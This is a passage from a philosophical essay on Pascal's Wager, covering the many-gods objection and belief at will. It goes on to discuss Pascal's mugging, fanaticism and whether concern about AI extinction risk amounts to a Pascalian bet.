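The anti-skepticism constraint excludes gods whose existence would undermine the reasoning for wagering on them. Pasternack imagines Descartes's evil deceiver rewarding his followers. If the deceiver exists, he is interfering with people's arithmetic and concepts, so a follower has no reason to trust the calculation that led them to follow him. Pasternack calls this a performative contradiction, like doubting one's own existence. He extends the argument to a god who saves only people who wear purple slippers indoors, if wearing them really is the most important thing in life. Anyone who accepted that would have to conclude that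 the sense of value they used to compare the prizes was badly wrong.

The slippers might instead be as trivial as they look, and the god might grant heaven for them anyway. Pasternack answers this case with the practical reason constraint. He borrows Kant's view that rational action presupposes a just universe, in which happiness finally goes to those who deserve it. Choosing the slipper god means acting against that presupposition. A god who forbids wagering fails in a similar way, because a wagerer would break the god's rule by choosing it.

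Pasternack accepts that philosophers dispute Kant's account and that the four constraints do not rule out every rival god. The Kantian constraint may also rule out too much, since a God who saves people for their faith does not distribute happiness according to moral worth. Pasternack grants that Kant rejected the Christian doctrine that Christ atones for the sins of others.

### Gods nobody can choose

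The constraints mostly concern whether an agent can sensibly choose a god. But the many-gods objection also relies on gods that nobody chooses. A farmer cannot choose a drought, but the chance of one still affects which crop to plant. Likewise, if the row for following a god is removed from the decision table, the column in which that god exists remains.

Some of these columns make no difference to the ranking of acts, once a higher chance of salvation counts as better than a lower one. If the evil deceiver rewards only his own followers and nobody follows him, every remaining act does equally badly in his column. The universalist god treats every act equally well.

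Loki is a harder case because Pasternack's own table has a question mark in every cell of the trickster's column, including the cell for people who follow the traditional God. If a question mark prevents the agent from calculating the value of following Loki, it also prevents the agent from calculating the value of following Pascal's God. Loki's column would make no difference either if his whims favoured nobody in particular, but that is a substantial assumption about a trickster.

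The god who forbids wagering may do real damage. Suppose the agent's credence is 1 per cent in Pascal's God and 2 per cent in a god who saves only people who do not wager:

| | Pascal's God (1%) | God who forbids wagering (2%) | No god (97%) | Chance of salvation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Saved | Not saved | Not saved | 1% |
| Do not wager | Not saved | Saved | Not saved | 2% |

Nobody can wager on the second god, but someone who loses interest in the argument would qualify for the reward. Pasternack could answer that anyone who has compared the two rows has already begun to wager, so this god would reject them whatever they did next. That answer doesn't work against Martin's god, who cares only whether people believe. To dismiss Martin's god, Pasternack needs the agent to find that god unlikely, which is the kind of outside judgment Pasternack hoped to do without.

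### Credences that evolve

Bartha's reply to the many-gods objection lets the agent's credences change. In *Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Bartha (2018) asks what happens if people follow Pascal's advice to live as believers do but still have some doubt. They face the Wager repeatedly, each time with new credences, until the credences settle. The mathematics comes from evolutionary game theory, where populations that do better than average grow. Bartha treats the wagers for different gods as populations competing for the agent's credence.

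Bartha first proposed the updating rule in 2012, and *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy's chapter, sets it out:

new credence in a god = old credence × (expected utility of wagering for that god ÷ average expected utility).

The average weights each wager by the agent's credence in its god. The utilities are Bartha's relative utilities, so salvation counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between a jealous god, who rewards only followers, and a universalist god:

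| | Jealous god exists (credence 1/2) | Universalist god exists (credence 1/2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for the jealous god | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wager for the universalist god | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The average is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. After one round the credences are

jealous god: 1/2 × (1 ÷ 3/4) = 2/3

universalist god: 1/2 × (1/2 ÷ 3/4) = 1/3.

A second round raises the credence in the jealous god to 6/7, and a third raises it to 42/43. Any positive starting credence in the jealous god eventually approaches 1. Bartha sums this up in The Philosophers' Magazine as "Nice gods finish last." An agent who starts with full credence in the universalist god keeps it, but even a slight doubt will grow. Bartha therefore accepts only stable equilibria, to which credences return after a small disturbance.

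Stability does not always favour jealous gods. In one of Oppy's examples, the agent considers atheism and two gods who both reward atheists, only one of whom also rewards its own followers. Atheism then has the highest expected utility. Bartha responds with a stricter test, on which an equilibrium must also survive the addition of new gods. If the new gods reward one another's followers but not atheists, atheism loses its advantage. With a full range of such gods in the table, this test favours the jealous god.

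Oppy then introduces a "jealous cartel", a group of gods who accept one another's followers and nobody else's. If an agent divides credence equally among a lone jealous god and the two members of a cartel, credence in the lone god falls from 1/3 to 1/5 after one round and to 1/17 after the next. The cartel fails Bartha's stability test because a small shift of credence from one member to the other does not reverse itself. Oppy sees no problem with this, since wagering for either member earns the reward of both. Bartha was unsure whether gods of other types could pass the stricter test.

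A more basic difficulty is that, in the worked example, credence in the universalist god fell from 1/2 to 1/3 although the agent learned nothing about whether this god exists. The rule may describe how belief grows in someone who goes to mass every week, but it is much less plausible as a standard for what to believe, since a god is no less likely to exist just because following him is pointless.

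Mougin and Sober (1994), in *Betting against Pascal's Wager*, think only one traditional objection succeeds, which is that Pascal assumes a particular theology without justifying it. Bartha describes Sober's point as a charge that Pascal is not prudential enough, because he lets the payoffs decide whether to believe in God but not whether to believe that God admits only believers to heaven. In Sober's model, both beliefs can change for prudential reasons, and the agent can end in stable religious belief or stable atheism. For instance, an atheist who comes to think that God, if there is one, rewards honest doubt has no reason to convert.

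### Acting as believers do

Pascal's imagined opponent raises the problem with the rows when he says he is "so made that" he "cannot believe". Doxastic voluntarism, the view that people can choose what to believe, is hard to accept if it means choosing directly, because nobody could decide to believe that the year is 1660, even for a million dollars.

Pascal agrees that people cannot believe at will. Shaffer (2017), in *A Thoroughly Modern Wager*, describes Pascal's recommendation of masses and holy water as advice to acquire the belief indirectly. Franklin goes further and reads Pascal's conclusion as "strictly about action", which makes the inability to believe at will irrelevant. He also denies that the convert is self-deceived. Pascal belonged to the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, and held that faith is a gift from God. On that view, going to mass can at most remove obstacles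 to faith.

This seems a good answer, which may be why the problem takes up so little of Bartha and Pasternack's volume. The index lists only one page for doxastic voluntarism, page 107, in Jordan's chapter on William James. But the answer changes the probabilities. If God rewards only belief, an agent with a credence of 1/100 in God and a one-in-five chance of coming to believe has a 1/500 chance of salvation. The lower chance makes no difference if the prize is infinite, but it does if the prize is finite or if we choose between rival gods by probability. A follower of Pascal might reply that God would reward the effort even if it failed.

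Jackson distinguishes two kinds of wager. In the doxastic wager, people believe in God or take steps towards believing. In the acceptance wager, they act as if God exists, by praying, going to church and joining a religious community, whether or not they believe. The acceptance wager doesn't require control over belief. But Oppy points out that it is unclear whether anything less than belief earns the reward in Pascal's theology. Pascal attacked the Jesuit Sirmond for suggesting that good works done "as if" from love of God might be enough. People who make the acceptance wager are therefore betting on a more lenient God than Pascal's, and their decision table needs a column for that God.

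### Sincerity and evidence

William James thought that faith adopted after such a calculation would be hollow. In God's place, he wrote, we would probably enjoy "cutting off believers of this pattern from their infinite reward". Franklin answers that people's motives for accepting a conclusion don't affect whether the argument is valid. That is true, but James's remark also bears on a premise. If God turns away mercenary believers, the table wrongly assigns them an infinite reward, and it needs separate rows for mercenary and sincere wagering.

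Jackson has a better reply. Motives change, and someone who first goes to church for the reward may come to care about God. Pascal recommends a way of life rather than a single act, so there is time for this to happen. Jackson adds that a person can have good motives from the start if they wager because a relationship with a good creator would be valuable in itself. James's objection still applies to people who only ever want the reward.

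The English mathematician William Clifford held that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence, partly because such beliefs make society credulous. Bartha replies to this strict evidentialism that recent philosophy casts doubt on whether any belief is completely independent of practical considerations. He cites pragmatic encroachment, the idea that what is at stake can affect whether a belief is justified. This gives Pascal limited help, because he needs high stakes to justify belief on less evidence, and in the usual examples they mean that a person needs more, as when someone with a nut allergy checks the label twice.

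The acceptance wager does better here too. Clifford's rule is about belief, so a doubter can go to mass without breaking it. Clifford could still object if the doubter goes hoping that the doubts will fade without new evidence. Pascal admits that the practice "will deaden your acuteness" (in one translation), which would not reassure Clifford.

Franklin suggests a version of the Wager that an evidentialist could accept. Pascal asks whether an heir who found the deeds to a house would assume they were false and not bother to examine them. If the possible prize is large and the evidence thin, it is sensible to look for more evidence first, by reading, talking to believers and perhaps praying. James thought it hard to judge a religion from the outside, and Jackson suggests that some of the evidence may be available only to people who practise it. Going to mass could then be a way of investigating.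 But someone who attends only Catholic services will learn much more about the Catholic God than about the other gods in the table.

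## Pascal's mugging and the priority of AI risk

In the finite Wager, a large enough reward can make up for any positive credence, however low. The same arithmetic applies whoever makes the offer, so a stranger could exploit it. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. He called the problem Pascal's mugging. The name now covers any case in which a tiny probability of a huge but finite payoff decides what an expected-utility maximiser does.

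Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the better-known version, is a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk a man called Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day, then raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 of getting back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money. Pascal can keep refusing if his credence falls fast enough as the promises grow.

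The mugger then claims magical powers to deliver any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and would keep any promise at all, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. That fixes his credence before the mugger has named the reward. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who values every happy day equally and has no aversion to risk. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion of them:

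(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion days = 100 days.

This is 99 days more than the wallet is worth. Pascal says he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet. Hájek and Jackson point out that any stranger in a crowd has some tiny chance of possessing the same powers, so Pascal should walk up to people and give his wallet away without waiting for a mugger.

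### The charge against AI risk

The index of Bartha and Pasternack's volume has no entry for Pascal's mugging or AI. Other writers have compared the Wager to AI risk, the risk that advanced AI systems kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. On a panel with the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio insisted that the possibility of such harm made it irresponsible not to guard against it. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow writes that this argument "struck me as an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager". From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* also likens worries about AI to theology, and suggests that a billion-dollar political campaign about the original Wager "might be more honest".

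Doctorow's own objection is that the gambler can never tell when the bet is lost. More than $1.4 trillion has gone into AI without producing a godlike machine, he writes, and believers can always ask for more. But that money went into building AI, whereas Bengio was arguing for making it safe. People who fear AI could also keep moving back the date of the disaster they predict, but some have named dates only a few years away, whereas Pascal's gambler can't learn the result before death.

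Several objections to the Wager don't apply here. Eight billion lives is a finite stake, so the argument doesn't need infinite arithmetic, and tossing a coin to decide whether to take a worthwhile precaution is worth less than taking it. People can't believe at will, but they can fund research or regulate AI companies without believing that a catastrophe is coming. Motives don't matter much either, since a safeguard works just as well if the engineer built it for the salary.

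The dominance argument doesn't carry over either, because precautions have drawbacks. In *The Philosophical Bet We All Need to Make*, Stuart (2025) explicitly applies the Wager to AI's effects on work and education, and argues that the drawbacks of preparing are small compared with the risks of not preparing. Because those drawbacks aren't zero, his argument also depends on how probable the changes are, and he appeals to mounting evidence that they are coming.

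*Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, a 2020 article by the philosopher Derek Leben, keeps the infinite stakes. Leben first sets out a Pascalian argument against creating general AI: any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and AI might plausibly cause it. The word "plausible" is meant to exclude cases like the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

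Hájek and Jackson cite Leben for the conclusion that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, but he goes on to reject that conclusion. Humanity might also die out because it failed to create AI, if it faced some other threat that only a superintelligent system could have stopped. Leben thinks the two infinite losses cancel out, leaving finite benefits such as an end to poverty and disease, which favour creating AI.

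The losses don't cancel, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined. If both choices might lead to an infinite loss, both have an expected utility of −∞, and adding the benefit of ending poverty to one of them leaves it at −∞. The two choices therefore tie, as wagering and the coin toss did. Breaking the tie by probability, as Schlesinger did for salvation, means choosing whichever act makes extinction less likely. Leben doesn't compare the two probabilities, so he hasn't shown that creating AI makes extinction less likely than not creating it.

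### Muggers with opposite offers

Leben's second catastrophe resembles a rival god, who rewards the opposite choice. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, use the same idea against the mugger. Their paper continues Bostrom's dialogue, with a Pascal who refuses to fix his credence in advance. He offers a formula instead, on which the chance of receiving x days of bliss is

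1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)).

Multiplying Pascal's probability by the x days promised gives an expected value below one millionth of a day, however large x is. The mugger then introduces his boss and explains that whenever he promises x days, another 2ˣ colleagues silently promise the same, so the expected value grows without limit as x increases. Pascal could choose a formula that makes the probability fall faster, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

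A stranger rescues Pascal by asking about the other people in the alley. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused to pay. Pascal has no reason to think this is less likely than the mugger's story, so the two remote chances cancel. Someone with the powers the mugger claims would also have little need for a wallet, so the demand for one counts against his claim.

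The cancellation has to be almost exact. With Bostrom's numbers, paying is worth 100 days before subtracting the value of the wallet, so a mismatch of more than 1 per cent between the two credences would make paying worthwhile. A bigger promise would require an even closer match. Hiller and Hasan's mugger protests that he has at least given his word, which the imaginary benefactors haven't. If his word counts for anything, the problem returns. The reply works only if Pascal has no more reason to expect bliss from paying than from refusing, which seems right when the promise comes from a man in an alley who claims to be from the Seventh Dimension.

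Hiller and Hasan don't recommend ignoring small chances in general. One car journey adds very slightly to the harm from climate change. It might also do some good by accident, but harm is more likely, so the small chance of harm still counts. The same goes for AI if there is evidence that careless development is more dangerous than careful development.

The effects of particular precautions are less certain. A safety technique might make AI systems more reliable, and so easier to sell, which could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. A delay might prevent a catastrophe, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead. Unlike the mugger's rivals, these possibilities can be investigated, and there's no reason to expect them to balance exactly.

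The balance may be closer for everyday acts. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Dylan Balfour imagines a mugger in a pub who wants a pint. The mugger appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, not to magic. Balfour argues that expected utility theory implies that we should devote even trivial decisions to humanity's long-term wellbeing, and that this may be a reason to abandon the theory. Hiller and Hasan reply that at least some of these chances are symmetrical, since buying the pint and not buying it might each save humanity by some absurd chain of events.

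### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A simpler way for Pascal to keep his wallet is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith proposed in 2014 that every decision has a probability threshold below which a rational agent need not consider an outcome. With a threshold of one in a trillion, Pascal could ignore the mugger. Bradley Monton, who had defended the Wager against the coin-toss objection, also argued in 2019 for ignoring very small probabilities.

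A rule of ignoring small probabilities runs into trouble because any probability is made up of smaller ones. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity in the next ten years, spread evenly over that time. The chance of this happening in any particular second is about one in 30 billion. Someone who ignores everything below one in a billion could ignore each second in turn, and so ignore the risk for the whole decade. To avoid this, the rule needs some principle for grouping outcomes.

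Scenarios can be divided in the same way. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calls most stories of AI doom "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. Each detailed story may well be very improbable, but this doesn't show that their combined probability is very low.

A threshold can also give odd results. Hájek and Jackson describe Patrick Kaczmarek's case of a warlord who, in exchange for a wallet, will release a life-saving medicine if it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance of snow is tiny, yet paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger. Some philosophers would therefore ignore only "outlandish" possibilities, though they have struggled to define the term.

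People who refuse to ignore small probabilities may end up accepting fanaticism, the view that for any sure finite good and any positive probability, some larger finite good at that probability is better. Hájek and Jackson compare a donation that certainly saves 1,000 people from malaria with a one-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion. The second saves 100,000 people in expectation, but many would choose the first. A fanatic holds that even if this choice is right, some number larger than a billion would make the gamble better.

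Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either be extraordinarily averse to risk or have intransitive preferences, which means preferring A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A series of trades shows why. Someone certain to save 1,000 people could trade that for a 99 per cent chance of saving a million, then trade that for a 98 per cent chance of saving a billion, and so on, each time giving up about a hundredth of the remaining chance for a prize a thousand times larger. Each trade looks attractive, but after 3,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in 10 trillion. Someone who would rather save the original 1,000 people must either refuse one of the trades, however large its prize, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

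One way to refuse the mugger is to bound utility, so that no outcome can be worth more than some maximum and larger prizes eventually add little value. Suppose nothing could be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days. The mugger's best offer is then worth one ten-billionth of a day. A bound is quite plausible for one man's happiness, and some decision theorists think all utility is bounded. It is much less plausible for other people's lives, because close to the maximum, saving another billion people would add almost nothing.

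According to Hájek and Jackson, Petra Kosonen has argued that people who ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps, series of bets that guarantee a loss. Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. Jeffrey Russell finds plausible principles on both sides and thinks that both accepting and rejecting fanaticism lead to trouble. An advocate of AI safety would do better not to depend on the outcome of this dispute.

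### Estimates of AI risk

The most common reply to the charge is that the probabilities aren't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction is in the next decade, gave figures like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. The essay's own guess is about 1 per cent. That is roughly the share of people with red hair, and it isn't paranoid to expect to meet a redhead. The essay contrasts AI with malaria vaccines, which have only a Pascalian chance of wiping out humanity.

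People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to take jobs preventing one, as the essay admits, but a broader group gives similar answers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 per cent or higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds from leading researchers of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". Scott Alexander's estimates range from one in five to one in three, according to Pinker's later essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

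Sceptics tend to dispute the reasoning without giving a probability. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are nearly useless, and that estimates should start from the base rate for human extinction, which is zero. But nobody could observe a higher base rate for their own species. An estimate that starts at exactly zero also stays there whatever the evidence, like the strict atheist's credence in God. A review in Lawfare of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, calls their central thesis unproven. The lack of proof is a good reason not to be certain of doom, but an unproven claim can still have a probability of 10 per cent.

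These estimates are opinions, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. But AI risk would count as a Pascal's mugging only if its probability were far below any of them. Suppose a sceptic gives the surveyed researchers only one chance in 100 of being right about a 10 per cent risk, and otherwise puts the risk at zero. The sceptic's overall probability is then one in 1,000, which is 10 trillion times Pascal's credence in the mugger. To reach a probability as low as Pascal's, the sceptic would have to be almost completely certain that the researchers are wrong.

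### One person's contribution

A high probability of catastrophe doesn't by itself justify a donation or a change of career, because these may not make the catastrophe any less likely. The mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses how much such actions could reduce the risk in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Jacob Tsimerman, who announced just after receiving a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, had asked Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they will save over eight million lives in expectation.

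This figure is for a whole field. To see what it might mean for one person, suppose that 1,000 researchers share the credit equally and that eight billion people are at risk. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Assumption about the research | Effect of one career on the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 1 million lower | 8,000 |
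| It has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, and otherwise no effect | 1 in 100 million lower | 80 |
| It also has a 2 per cent chance of raising the risk by the same amount | 1 in 100 million higher | −80 |

The table does not include the overall probability of extinction. That probability limits how much anyone could reduce the risk, but a 20 per cent risk that nobody can change gives no reason to donate.

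A one-in-100-million chance is small, but people act on similar chances when they vote. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* uses this comparison to argue that working on causes with such small chances of success need not be a mugging. Suppose a vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. The vote's expected value to the public is then $30,000. If every voter ignored the chance of making a difference, they would together ignore the whole election. Likewise, 1,000 researchers who each ignored a one-in-a-million effect would together ignore a one-in-1,000 effect.

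The comparison with voting is limited. Polls and past results help to estimate the chance that a vote is decisive, and a vote for a candidate never counts against that candidate. Nobody has comparable evidence about a career in AI safety, and the last row of the table shows how easily the sign can change. AI safety work is also commonly compared to home insurance, which people sensibly buy against fires that will probably never happen. But an insurer has agreed to pay if the house burns down, while a safety researcher may work for decades on a method that fails when it is needed.

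So far the calculation has counted only people alive now. A comment under *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that critics have a different tiny probability in mind, the probability that the future will contain septillions of people. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a future with one septillion (10²⁴) people, and that a career has a one-in-a-million chance of saving it. The expected number of lives saved is

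1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 × 10²⁴ = 1 billion.

This is far larger than the 8,000 in the table, and all of it comes from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, the same probability that Bostrom's Pascal gave to the mugger's having magical powers. The commenter adds that a high risk of near-term extinction makes such a vast future even less likely, so insisting on a high risk strengthens the comparison with Pascal. The essay's author also thinks people reason badly about chances this small. Anyone who picks the best-looking option from many uncertain ones will tend to pick one they have overestimated, and the error is likely to be larger for more speculative options.

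Someone who bounds utility or ignores minute probabilities can leave out the septillions of future lives and count only the eight billion people now alive. They would then compare an expected 8,000, 80 or −80 lives saved with what the same career could achieve against malaria.
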